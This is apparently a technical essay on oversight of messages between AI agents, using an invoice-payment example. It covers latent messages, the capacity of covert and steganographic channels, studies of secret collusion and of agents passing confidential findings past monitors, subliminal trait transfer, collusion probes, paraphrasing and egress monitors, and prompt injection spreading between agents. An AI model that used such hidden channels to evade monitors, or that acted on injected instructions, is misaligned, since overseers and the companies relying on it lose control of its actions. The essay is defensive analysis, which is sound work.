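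The usual argument for latent messages is that they can carry more information than text. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of *V* tokens conveys at most log₂ *V* bits, which Liu puts at 15 to 17. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 32 bits, takes up 131,072 bits, as much as about 8,000 tokens can carry. But this figure measures storage, and the receiver may be able to use only a small part of it. Many jobs also need very little information. About 62 bits, or four tokens, are enough to identify any one of the 3 × 10¹⁸ messages that the company's payment schema allows.

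Agents also have to transmit all those numbers. A key-value cache, the largest of the three kinds of latent message, holds vectors for every token at every layer. A model with 32 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per layer for each token needs about 131,000 bytes per token. If the sixty-word payment request is about 80 tokens long, its cache takes up ten megabytes, compared with roughly 300 bytes for the text.

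### Speed, tokens and accuracy

Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which agents that exchanged vectors finished tasks four times faster than agents that wrote to each other. They also generated 70.8% to 83.7% fewer tokens, and their accuracy was up to 14.6% higher.

The speed gain makes sense because a model has to write text one token at a time and the receiver then has to process it. The accuracy figure is the best of several results. Token counts make latent messages look somewhat more efficient than they are, because they omit the work of computing and moving the vectors. Liu also warns against ranking latent methods by their published results, because the studies use different models, hardware, baselines and definitions of delay.

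Agents can get part of the saving while still using text, as they did when AutoForm encouraged them to choose a format other than prose. A fair test of latent messages would therefore compare them with terse text as well as with the wordy prose that agents write by default.

Liu recommends latent messages when two agents work closely together, use the same model or compatible ones, have to respond fast, and exchange intermediate results that no user needs to see. The purchasing and payments agents might meet the first two conditions. But a payment can wait a few seconds, and an auditor will want to see the request.

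### Experiments, products and a draft ban

Developers need access to the internals of both models to copy vectors from one into the other. Liu says the release of open-weight models made this practical, and the 18 main works in the survey are research methods. An AI developer could link its own models this way, but a company that rents models from two providers normally cannot.

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that agents were starting to communicate in neuralese. As Scribner notes, Smith did not say which agents do so or how common it is, and the known cases come from controlled experiments. One of the passages Scribner quotes is instead about models' reasoning, which they increasingly do internally rather than writing it out. An agent that reasons without words can still write its requests in English, and all the agents' messages that METR recovered from the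 July incident were text.

Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its AI models that, according to Scribner, prohibits them from using neuralese to reason or to communicate with other AI systems. Baronchelli quotes the code's rationale: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it."

Developers can easily obey such a rule for vectors that pass between models, because somebody has to build the connection. The rule is harder to apply to reasoning, because every language model computes with vectors before it writes a word. It would have to limit how much a model may work out before writing something down. Text can also break the rule if neuralese covers everything "unintelligible to" humans, as in Baronchelli's summary of the report Microsoft published with Smith's warning. By that definition, "@D8fB" is neuralese too, although no developer chose it. To enforce the ban, Microsoft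 would have to test when a message has stopped being readable. The experiments by Carmeli and colleagues suggest measuring how much worse an uninformed reader does than the intended receiver.

### Training for short and readable codes

Brevity need not lead to private codes if training also rewards readability. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, tried this with small neural networks that learn by trial and error in a predator-prey game and a search-and-rescue task. Each network compresses what it observes into discrete symbols and sends them to its teammates. To give the symbols a meaning that people can follow, the researchers first had language models do the same tasks and talk in English. Training then penalises a network by

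1 − cos(*m*, *r*)

where *m* is the vector for its symbols and *r* the vector for the English message that a language model sent in the same situation. The penalty is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. A further term pushes teammates to send similar messages at about the same time. The pressure to compress starts low and rises as training goes on, so the networks can settle on meanings before they have to be brief.

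Du and colleagues report better task performance, efficiency and interpretability than earlier methods achieved. However, the penalty works only in situations for which they have an English example, so it can't keep messages about new situations close to English. Closeness between vectors is also only a rough guide to similarity in meaning. A language model may well give similar vectors to "Pay the invoice" and "do not pay the invoice", because they share a subject and most of their words. The experiments also don't show whether the method would work for agents built on language models, which already know a human language and drift away from it during use.

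### Translating vectors into English

The obvious way to make latent messages readable is to translate them. A natural language autoencoder is one attempt at this kind of translation, although it was designed to explain a model's internal state, not messages between agents. One model writes a short English explanation of a vector from inside a language model, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the explanation alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt vector match the original closely. If it does, the explanation must contain a lot of information about the vector.

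An explanation can let the second model rebuild the vector accurately without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no score based on how well the rebuilt vector matches the original can show whether a reader will learn the truth. Suppose the first model wrote "paid" whenever the vector meant "unpaid" and "unpaid" whenever it meant "paid", and the second model swapped the words back before rebuilding the vector. The match would be as good as before, but the explanations would mislead anyone who read them.

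Denamganaï then tested the explanations in practice, on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a model wrote one true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. A judge, also a language model, had to rank the true account above the false ones. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with mismatched evidence, and 100% is a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the explanations, compared with 92% to 100% when given the original transcript. The explanations conveyed the general subject much better than the details, and monitors that only had to find the right conversation scored 58% to 74% for Qwen.

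An overseer with such a translator might learn that a latent message concerns a payment to Harlow Paper but not whether the amount is £1,200 or £2,100. This is a projection from small models and single vectors, and a message of many vectors could be easier or harder to translate. Two other ways of turning vectors into text did no better in the same kind of test, scoring 19% and at most 7%.

The vectors sometimes contain details that the explanations leave out. In another test, a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to answer one question about a vector, could detect whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. A probe may therefore be more useful than a translation for a danger that the company can name in advance, such as a changed amount, but it does not help with dangers that the company did not foresee.

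The translators can also drift into private conventions. In the Gemma pair, the second model understood its partner's explanations better than an outside model did, which suggests that this had happened. Denamganaï found that these conventions did not account for the poor scores, and found none in the Qwen pair.

### Fields with no room for new words

A closed schema keeps out invented words. If "priority" accepts only four values, a program will reject "@D8fB" before the payments agent sees it. The agents also have less reason to abbreviate, because six short fields leave little to cut. An open "notes" field would let invented words back in, and so would any place outside the schema where agents can leave text, such as the folder names that OpenAI's agents used.

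But agents can still give an allowed value a new meaning. In the earlier example, the purchasing agent had no field for reporting that Harlow Paper's bank details had changed, so the best it could do was mark the payment as "low" priority. If it did this whenever something looked odd, the payments agent might learn to examine those invoices more closely. Every message would pass the schema check, and the log would show only "low".

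An overseer is more likely to notice a change in the meaning of a priority than in the meaning of a sentence, because there are only four priorities to watch. A program can count what the payments agent does with invoices at each priority. If the agent queries 2% of invoices marked "normal" and 30% of those marked "low", and the invoices are otherwise alike, then "low" probably no longer means just that the payment can wait.

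## How much room each channel leaves for hidden messages

If the payments agent learns to treat "low" as a warning, the purchasing agent can send that warning in messages that pass every check. An auditor may never find out whether agents are doing this, but can work out how much hidden information a message could carry and reduce that amount.

### Covert channels and the prisoners' problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. Even if the program's files and messages are blocked, the bill might leak information about the data, because the owner has to receive a copy. Lampson estimated that a restricted form of bill would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

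Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel because its purpose is to carry information. He used the term *covert channel* only for unintended routes, such as the program's effect on the computer's workload. A payment request is also a legitimate channel, and it may have room for a hidden message.

Steganography uses this spare room to hide one message inside another that looks ordinary. The standard model is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their letters and allows only those that look innocent. Here the agents are the prisoners and the auditor is the warden. A passive warden only reads the letters, but most defences need an active warden, who can also rewrite them or hold them back.

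### Counting the messages that would pass

Suppose that *N* different messages would all pass as correct in a given situation. By choosing one of them, the sender can tell the receiver at most

log₂ *N* bits

because one bit separates two cases, two bits separate four, and so on. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, apply the same limit to any message that software reduces to one of a fixed number of forms, whatever private information the sender holds.

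In the typed request, the invoice on file fixes the action, the invoice number, the payee and the amount. The sender can still choose any of five acceptable days and, if nobody checks which priority an invoice deserves, any of four priorities. That makes 5 × 4 = 20 acceptable messages, which leaves room for log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 hidden bits. JSON also lets a sender list the six fields in any of 720 orders, which would add log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 bits. Rewriting each message into one standard form, called canonicalisation, removes those 9.5 bits. An honest sender loses nothing, because the order of the fields has no meaning.

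A natural-language paragraph leaves more room for hidden messages than a structured message does. The purchasing agent can write "pay" or "settle", and can mention the delivery before or after the amount. With 20 such two-way choices, about a million different paragraphs would make the same request, and the choice among them could carry 20 hidden bits.

| Form of the request | Messages that would pass | Bits per message | Bytes over 1,000 messages |
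| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typed, standard field order | 20 | 4.3 | 540 |
| Typed, any field order | 14,400 | 13.8 | 1,730 |
| Paragraph with 20 two-way choices | 1,048,576 | 20 | 2,500 |

The figure for the paragraph is an illustration and probably too low, since nobody can list every acceptable way to ask for a payment. The only certain limit comes from the paragraph's length. At Liu's upper estimate of 17 bits per token, 80 tokens can carry at most about 1,360 bits. For a latent message, the certain limit is its storage size, which for a single hidden state is nearly a hundred times the paragraph's limit. An auditor cannot lower this limit by counting acceptable messages, because nobody knows which vectors would count as a correct payment request. Of the three, only the typed message has a limit that is both small and easy to prove.

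The count of possible hidden bits has to include fields that look harmless. If the purchasing agent wrote its own four-digit message numbers and nobody checked their sequence, each number could carry log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, three times as much as the day and the priority together. The harness should assign the numbers instead. Adding a "notes" field would leave as much room for hidden messages as free text does.

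An agent can also hide information in the timing and order of its messages. If it can send a request at any minute of an eight-hour day, it has 480 possible sending times, so its choice can carry 8.9 bits to a receiver who can see when the request was sent. If the harness fixes the times but the agent chooses the order of twenty waiting requests, the order can carry 61 bits, or about three per request. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) notes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Structure therefore reduces the room for hidden messages but does not eliminate it.

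### When hidden messages leave a trace

An agent that uses the spare room may send its messages in unusual proportions, and an auditor can look for this. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a report on work first presented in 1998, measures the change by the relative entropy between ordinary and altered messages:

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(*m*) × log₂(P_C(*m*) / P_S(*m*))

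P_C(*m*) is the probability of message *m* when the sender hides nothing, and P_S(*m*) is its probability when the sender hides something. The sum runs over all possible messages and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical, in which case Cachin calls the hiding perfectly secure.

Suppose an honest purchasing agent marks 90% of invoices "normal" and 10% "low", while one with something to hide uses each value half the time. Then

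D = 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.53

Cachin shows that an auditor who never accuses an innocent sender will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−D), which is 69% here. A single message is therefore weak evidence. But if the messages are independent and the auditor tolerates a small fixed rate of false accusations, the best test's chance of a miss eventually falls by a factor of about 40 with every ten messages.

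To leave no trace, an agent has to imitate the honest proportions, and this costs it room. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that the number of bits it can hide per message then approaches the entropy of the honest messages:

H = −Σ P_C(*m*) × log₂ P_C(*m*)

For the priorities above, H is 0.47 bits, compared with 2 bits if all four values were equally likely. If honest agents use the five days equally often, the whole request has room for 2.8 untraceable bits instead of 4.3. A company can therefore reduce the room for hidden messages by making its honest agents more predictable, without changing the schema.

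These calculations require the honest probabilities. The company could estimate them for a priority field from past invoices that it trusts, but past invoices help little with a sixty-word paragraph, because almost every one is new. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that estimating them for a model's written reasoning is circular, because an auditor would already have to know which samples contain nothing hidden.

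Pandey and colleagues consider an auditor who knows exactly how often an honest agent sends each message for each task, but cannot see which private record each message was based on. They prove that two agents can look identical to this auditor even when one reveals nothing about a private detail and the other reveals it completely. The auditor can be sure how much leaks only if the task determines the whole message or the private information itself.

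### What a few bits can do

How much 4.3 bits matters depends on the size of the secret. To pass on a 256-bit encryption key, the purchasing agent would need 13 paragraphs or 60 typed requests. At fifty invoices a day, that would take about two hours with paragraphs and more than a working day with typed requests. But the answer to a yes-or-no question fits into one message of either kind.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how many bits an agent can leak does not necessarily limit the harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, but an agent that can reason may pick out the most harmful fact, such as whether a patient has a particular diagnosis, and use all the remaining capacity to send it. The receiver has to know which fact the signal concerns, but background knowledge that both agents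 share may make this clear without any message.

According to Schroeder de Witt, a limit on bits supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The sender does not reason strategically.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared background to settle on the same harmful fact.
- The remaining room is smaller than the uncertainty about the most harmful fact, which is at most one bit for a yes-or-no fact.

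The typed request, with its 4.3 bits, does not meet the last condition for a yes-or-no fact. The argument is theoretical and concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often agents would behave this way. Capacity limits are still useful for keys, customer lists and other secrets that do more harm the more of them gets out. But a tighter schema offers little protection if the purchasing agent knows a single damaging fact, such as that the company is about to run out of money. It would be safer not to give the agent that fact.

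### Evaluations of secret collusion

Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, gave the first formal account of agents that coordinate against their designers' rules and hide this in innocent-looking messages. They write an agent's objective as *J* = *g* + *h*, where *g* is its main goal and *h* covers conditions such as not committing fraud. If colluding improves *g*, and *h* falls only when somebody catches the agents, then

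*J*(secret collusion) > *J*(normal behaviour) > *J*(open collusion)

A badly specified objective can lead to this even when no agent intends to deceive. Two agents rewarded for each invoice paid on time might both score higher by skipping checks, as long as nobody noticed.

The inequality assumes that secret collusion is never detected. If an auditor catches it with probability *p* and the penalty is *L*, collusion is worthwhile only when the gain in *g* exceeds *p* × *L*. A mediocre monitor could therefore deter collusion if the penalty is large. But penalties applied during training can backfire, as they can with written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite earlier work in which hidden communication emerged from training against an overseer.

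Motwani and colleagues also tested six models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Without discussing it, two copies of GPT-4 settled on the same simple code about 56% of the time and the same complex code about 16% of the time. In a group test, GPT-4 got hidden content past an overseer in about 26% of attempts. The researchers concluded that the models of the time could not use advanced steganography and that monitoring, with standard security measures, would probably contain the risk. But they found that ability had increased rapidly with GPT-4 and called for continued testing.

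Later evaluations have weakened that reassurance, and a company can no longer count on its agents being unable to agree on a code. In early 2026, Anwar and colleagues still called models' steganographic abilities nascent, because models could reason in simple codes when told to but did worse with complex ones. In September, *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reported that some pairs of frontier agents learned to pass on a confidential finding through routine updates that a monitor had approved.

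### Traits that pass through filtered data

Information can also pass between models when no agent is trying to hide anything. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the plain numbers and trained a "student" model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls about 60% of the time, up from 12% before training. Misaligned behaviour passed from teacher to student in a similar way.

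The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model, and generally did not otherwise. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof that if two models start from the same weights, a small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. The numbers had no such effect when a model read them in its prompt rather than being trained on them.

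This becomes a concern if the company trains one agent on another's message logs, as it might naturally do with logs of successful work, but the purchasing agent can't use it to influence the payments agent through an ordinary request. A strict format would not prevent it, because the lists of numbers already had one. Ten numbers from 0 to 999 can carry about 100 bits, so even a fully typed message can leave a lot of room for hidden information. A better precaution would be to use an unrelated base model for the agent that learns from the logs.

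### Testing for hidden content

Since the wording of a message may give nothing away, Anwar and colleagues measure how much the message helps its reader. They compare the intended receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know any private code. If *I* is the improvement in a reader's decisions from seeing the message, the steganographic gap is

Δ = *I*(receiver) − *I*(sentinel)

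Dividing Δ by *I*(receiver) gives the share of the useful content that only the receiver can use. One experiment trained models to reason in code words while keeping track of coin flips. The reasoning raised the accuracy of the model that wrote it by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that did not know the code words got almost none of this benefit, and the share was 0.92. When the receiver and sentinel were the same model, the share was about zero. In a related test, giving sentinels more time to reason narrowed the gap, because they worked out the code more often.

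The company could apply this to payments by copying a request, giving it to a fresh payments agent with the same instructions but no shared history, and comparing the two agents' decisions in a test environment. If only the experienced agent queries invoices marked "low", the word has acquired a meaning between that agent and the sender. The test does not change or delay honest messages, but it needs an extra run for each sampled request and a copy of the payment system in which no real money moves. It would also miss hidden content that has an effect only much later.

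A message can be harmful even when the gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications in a tone that reflected the applicant's nationality, so that nationality decided the outcome. With the summary, the sentinel predicted the decisions as well as the receiver did, at 88% each, so there was no positive gap. Any capable reader who looked for the information could have found it.

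Other researchers examine the agents' internal activity. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) uses four open-weight models. It records each agent's internal vectors at the end of its public messages and trains a linear probe on them to separate colluding agents from honest ones. Another detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose internal state drifts from that of normal agents. According to *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), published results made collusion detection look close to solved.

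But if only the colluding agents were told to collude, a probe may detect the instruction rather than the decision to follow it. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* therefore adds agents that receive the same instruction and refuse. In another test, it trains the collusive goal into a model's weights, so no prompt mentions collusion. The probes still detected these agents, even from messages written before they had said anything suspicious in public. That is encouraging, because a real colluder may have no instruction to collude in its prompt. But the method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that rents its models would have to rely on the provider.

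### Templates that leave no choice

The strictest defence is a template that leaves the sender nothing to choose. Pandey and colleagues tested one in a simulated task. An agent reads an incident report and writes three lines: the kind of fault, its severity and a short summary. The receiver uses only the kind of fault and the severity to select one of 16 routes. The reports also contain administrative details irrelevant to routing. The small model in the test, Qwen2.5-1.5B, stated at least one of these details in 18.8% of its honest messages, despite instructions not to.

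A program then replaced each message with a fixed string for its route, or with "REJECT". Seventeen possible strings can carry at most log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits, and nearly all of that goes on naming the correct route. Take a private yes-or-no detail that is equally likely to be true or false on every route. Pandey and colleagues prove that the string reveals at most

2*ε* bits

about it, where *ε* is the share of incidents that the agent sends to the wrong route. At the measured error rate of 1.4%, this is 0.028 bits. The limit holds even if sender and receiver share a secret key. An agent can leak more only by misrouting more incidents, and anyone who knows the correct routes can count those.

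The template did not change the receiver's decision in any of the test's 57,344 comparisons. But the receiver had never used the summary, and the defence does not work for a receiver that needs free text.

For the invoice, the company could require the earliest allowed day and calculate the priority from the due date. Software could then fill in all six fields from the company's records and let the purchasing agent only approve or decline, which leaves one bit for a hidden message. Lampson proposed the same arrangement for the bill, in which the customer calculates it and the service can only accept or reject the job, as with a purchase order. The drawback is that an honest purchasing agent could decline a suspicious invoice but not explain why.

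A schema with separate fields for the earliest and latest dates mostly moves the room for hidden messages from the purchasing agent to the payments agent. The purchasing agent no longer picks a day, so if someone checks the two dates, it can't use them to signal. The payments agent picks the day instead, and its choice can carry those 2.3 bits to anyone who sees when the money arrives, including Harlow Paper.

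### Rewriting messages

When the receiver needs prose, an overseer can have another model paraphrase each message before delivery. An ideal paraphraser would keep the meaning and replace all the wording, so the 20 two-way choices would carry no hidden information. Motwani and colleagues prove that the remaining hidden capacity is at most the semantic entropy, which is the uncertainty about what the sender will say rather than how. For example, if the sender requests payment on Wednesday, the paraphrase must keep the day, so the choice of day can still carry a hidden message. Even perfect paraphrasing therefore leaves a paragraph with about as much room as a typed message, plus whatever the agent can convey by choosing which true facts to mention.

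Real paraphrasers fall short of this. Anwar and colleagues tried two on the reasoning with code words. One was trained only to preserve the receiver's answers, and it did not make the reasoning much more useful to the sentinel. The other was also trained to reduce the steganographic gap, and it nearly eliminated the gap while the receiver did as well as before. It made the hidden content readable to the sentinel rather than deleting it, which helps an overseer who wants to know what the agents are communicating. But this paraphraser was trained on a code that the researchers had built in, and a code that agents invent may be harder to expose.

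Paraphrasing also adds a model call to every honest message and can introduce mistakes. If "ask me before you pay" becomes "feel free to ask me about the payment", the payments agent may send money to a fraudster. Motwani and colleagues warn that changing a message's meaning to remove more hidden content requires detailed knowledge of the task to avoid doing damage.

The same weaknesses make paraphrasing an uncertain test for hidden content. Anwar and colleagues say Anthropic is the only leading developer to have published evaluations meant to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic has a model paraphrase another model's reasoning, trains copies of the base model on the originals and on the paraphrases, and compares their performance. The copies may perform differently only because the paraphraser dropped an ordinary reasoning step, and they may perform equally well because a code survived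 the paraphrasing or because the base model never learned to use it.

### Delays, padding and budgets

Neither templates nor paraphrasing controls when a message leaves. Metere describes two remedies, random delays and release at fixed intervals. Random delays are easy to add and blur the timing, but some information still gets through. Fixed intervals close the timing channel because the timing no longer depends on the agent's choices. The company could send all its payment requests in one batch at four o'clock, sorted by invoice number. The fixed time would remove the 8.9 bits that the timing could carry, and the sorting would prevent the agent from hiding a message in the order. But an urgent payment might wait until the next afternoon.

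Padding brings every message to the same length, so an observer who cannot read encrypted messages learns nothing from their size. It does little to stop hidden messages to the intended receiver, who reads the text anyway. Filler messages, sent to keep traffic at a constant rate, prevent an outsider from telling when a real request goes out, but the payments agent still has to tell requests from filler. Both measures use extra bandwidth, and padding 300-byte requests to 1,000 bytes would more than triple the traffic. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway that combines padding and paced sending with strict schema checks, as a way to reduce hidden bandwidth but not eliminate it.

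A rate limit caps how much of the remaining room agents can use. Metere's system keeps a budget of suspicious bits for each destination, which refills over time. When the budget runs out, the system delays or blocks further suspicious messages. Suppose the company allowed 500 bits a day and counted all the room in each message against that budget. The payments agent could receive 115 typed requests or 25 paragraphs a day. Honest agents would reach this limit at the end of a busy month, and a scanned invoice attached to one request could use up the whole budget.

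### Monitors on outgoing messages

Metere's system passes all outgoing text through ten stages, some of which only measure while others rewrite or hold the message. Harmless changes, such as putting fields into a standard order, apply from the first day. Stages that alter wording can start by only recording the changes they would make, so a company can see how many legitimate messages they would affect. Metere, who works for the company behind the system, tested it against fifteen methods of hiding data in text, images and sound. The information that got through fell to zero for every method except one, which the system could not remove without ruining the image. This is weaker evidence than a count of permitted messages, which also covers methods that nobody has thought of yet.

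Monitors that only read messages can miss much of what is hidden in them. Pandey and colleagues tested monitors that looked at a message's structure, its characters or how probable its text was. These monitors scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor built with knowledge of the sender's method scored 0.65 on single messages and 0.97 on groups of 16.

Some patterns exist only across messages, so auditors have good reason to keep whole conversations and test the messages together. If an agent marks half its invoices "low", each message may look normal by itself, but an honest agent would not repeat the previous priority in every second message. However, if auditors wait for a group of 16 messages, the payments agent may already have acted on the first 15.

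## Prompt injection between agents, and typed fields as a defence

People search for hidden messages because they suspect the sender, but an honest purchasing agent can also send a harmful message by repeating something it has read. Prompt injection, where a model follows an instruction planted in text it was only meant to read, can pass from one agent to the next this way.

### From a supplier's document to a payment

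Suppose a fraudster posing as Harlow Paper sends the company an invoice with a note at the bottom about where the money should go. The note could reach the payments agent in four steps:

1. The purchasing agent opens the document to find the invoice number and the amount. The harness puts the whole document, including the note, into the model's context window.
2. The purchasing agent takes the note for useful information and copies it into its request.
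3. The harness delivers the request to the payments agent as a message from a colleague.
4. The payments agent's job is to carry out such requests, so it follows the note.

The fraudster can't write to the payments agent directly, and the purchasing agent can't move money. But the fraudster can get around both limits if the purchasing agent passes the note on to the payments agent, even without obeying it.

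The payments agent has little reason to be suspicious. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) points out that messages between agents are typically trusted and unfiltered. Models also have trouble telling who wrote a text. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites research in which models inferred the speaker from a text's form rather than its true source. Once the purchasing agent has paraphrased the note, even its form no longer shows that an outsider wrote it.

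*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "boundary laundering" and describes a working example. A user asks a lead agent to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of the company's job applicants. The lead agent gets the data from a database agent, summarises it and passes the summary to a notification agent. When the researchers planted text in the database, the lead and database agents behaved exactly as they would have without it, so an overseer watching only those two would have seen nothing wrong. But the notification agent sent Julie the summary and also emailed it to an outside address.

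### How often it spreads

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how often such attacks succeed. They took an existing benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, divided its tools among several specialist agents under a leader, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. With no defence beyond the models' own training, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. These figures include attacks that had to mislead only one agent, so they overstate how often injected text spreads from agent to agent. The attacks were also fixed in advance. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large public competition.

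*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how ideas spread between agents. Six agents worked on a shared programming project, and one of them was set up to spread an idea but could only send messages. The researchers counted another agent as infected if its memory file advocated the idea at the end. Concern for the welfare of AI systems spread in every model but one. The idea that AI should dominate people spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

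Spread was much weaker when the infected agent could write to only one colleague, who could then write to the others. This is partly because an idea can be lost at each hop. If it survives each hop 30% of the time, it survives two hops 9% of the time. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but currently limited.

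The invoice fraud is easier in one respect, because it doesn't need to persuade any agent for long. The note only has to pass from one agent to another once, and the payments agent only has to act on it once. A warning about self-spreading ideas might not help, since a new account number doesn't look like an idea.

### Whether a typed field can carry an instruction

Typed messages seem to offer a simple way out, because a field for an amount has no room for a note. Stated in full, the argument runs as follows:

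1. To make the payments agent do something harmful, the fraudster has to get a description of the harmful action to it.
2. A typed field accepts only values from a set that the developer fixed in advance.
3. No value in that set describes an action that the developer did not approve.

If all this is true, the supplier's document can't hijack the payments agent through a typed field.

The claims about the set of values are sound for a yes-or-no field or a choice from a list. Such a field can carry an existing instruction, such as "pay_invoice", but not a new one, so the slogan "a typed field cannot carry an instruction" is a little too strong. A fraudster who completely controlled the purchasing agent could still ask for an early payment or mark it "urgent".

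Numeric fields need a size limit. The invoice field in the company's schema accepts any whole number, and a 500-digit number can encode about 200 characters of text, which a capable model might decode. Capping invoice numbers at six digits prevents this.

The argument fails if any field is an open string, such as the "notes" field. Text can also get past a closed field through an error message. If the checker rejects a value and repeats it after "not a valid priority", the model still reads the text. The error message should name only the field that failed.

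Another weakness in the argument is that the fraudster often needs only a false value, not a new action. The payments agent already pays invoices, so changing "1200.00 GBP" to "2100.00 GBP" makes it overpay, and the message still fits the schema. No check of the message's form can catch a wrong amount, so software has to compare the amount with the company's original order.

### Inputs that a program can recognise

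The case for closed fields follows an older idea about software in general, known as language-theoretic security. In a December 2011 article, *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues proposed that developers treat a program's valid inputs as a language in the mathematical sense, meaning a set of strings. Before the program acts on an input, a *recogniser* should check whether the input belongs to that set and reject it if it doesn't.

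Some languages are harder to recognise than others. A machine with a fixed number of states can recognise the simplest, called regular languages. Nested data such as JSON also requires a stack to track which brackets are open. For the most powerful languages, no program can always tell whether an input is valid. Sassaman and colleagues therefore advise designers to choose the weakest language that does the job. They regard extra computing power in an input language as a privilege granted to an attacker.

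The article's example is the database language SQL. Developers used to defend databases by searching users' input for forbidden patterns, but such patterns can recognise only regular languages, and SQL has never been regular. It later became powerful enough to express any computation, which the article says makes full validation hopeless. The remedy is to define the small part of SQL that an application needs and generate a parser for that part alone.

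The company's payment schema is a remedy of this kind. With a limit on each field, it allows only a finite number of messages. Once software has put the fields in a standard order, even the simplest kind of machine can recognise these messages. Nobody can write a grammar that accepts every harmless payment request in English and rejects every harmful one. When a request is in prose, the payments agent's model has to judge the message and act on it in the same process.

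Language-theoretic security also requires all components to interpret an input the same way. Sassaman and colleagues describe website certificates that one program parsed as containing a single name and others as containing several, so an attacker could impersonate another site. Momot, Bratus and colleagues call such a mismatch a parser differential in *The Seven Turrets of Babel*.

The parser that checks a typed message to an agent may interpret it differently from the model that acts on it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* by putting text that resembled the start of a new record inside open text fields in JSON data. A parser treats this as ordinary text, but six models from late 2025 took it for real structure in 31.3% to 43.3% of the tests, and so reported, for example, the wrong author of a comment. One open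 field can therefore change how a model reads the closed fields around it, even when every field passes its check.

### Filters and trained priorities

Many companies try to keep free text and screen it with a filter, a small model that looks for planted instructions. This has the same weakness as searching for forbidden patterns in SQL. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) retested ten defences in June against a language model that rewrote the planted text over six rounds and was told only how often each version worked. A filter called PIGuard had stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. One of them used a bill that contained no command. The bill stated, as ordinary billing information, that the supplier had a new account, and the agent paid into it. The filter also deleted harmless text that the agent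 needed, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.7% to 43.9%.

AI developers also train models to rank instructions by source, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank anything in a document or a tool's result. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary obedience because it concerns which instruction the model follows when two conflict. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the first training of this kind, in 2024, used three ranks and trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of conflict. That paper extends the scheme to five ranks.

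Newer models resist planted instructions well. Choi and colleagues ran 935 such attacks on an agent using GPT-5.2 with no added defence, and 0.2% succeeded. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. This resistance requires no schema or second model, but it is a learned tendency, and *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites several evaluations that found it brittle in commercial models.

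Training of this kind has two further gaps when agents write to each other. First, in the systems that Peters-Gill and colleagues studied, each agent treats the agent that calls it as its user, so when the purchasing agent copies the supplier's note into its request, the receiving agent gives the note a user's rank instead of a document's. Second, ranking instructions doesn't protect against false data. The GPT-5.2 agent that resisted nearly all planted instructions was deceived by 49.1% of 108 attacks that disguised false data as trustworthy, for example by forging who had sent an email.

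### A quarantined model that returns only restricted types

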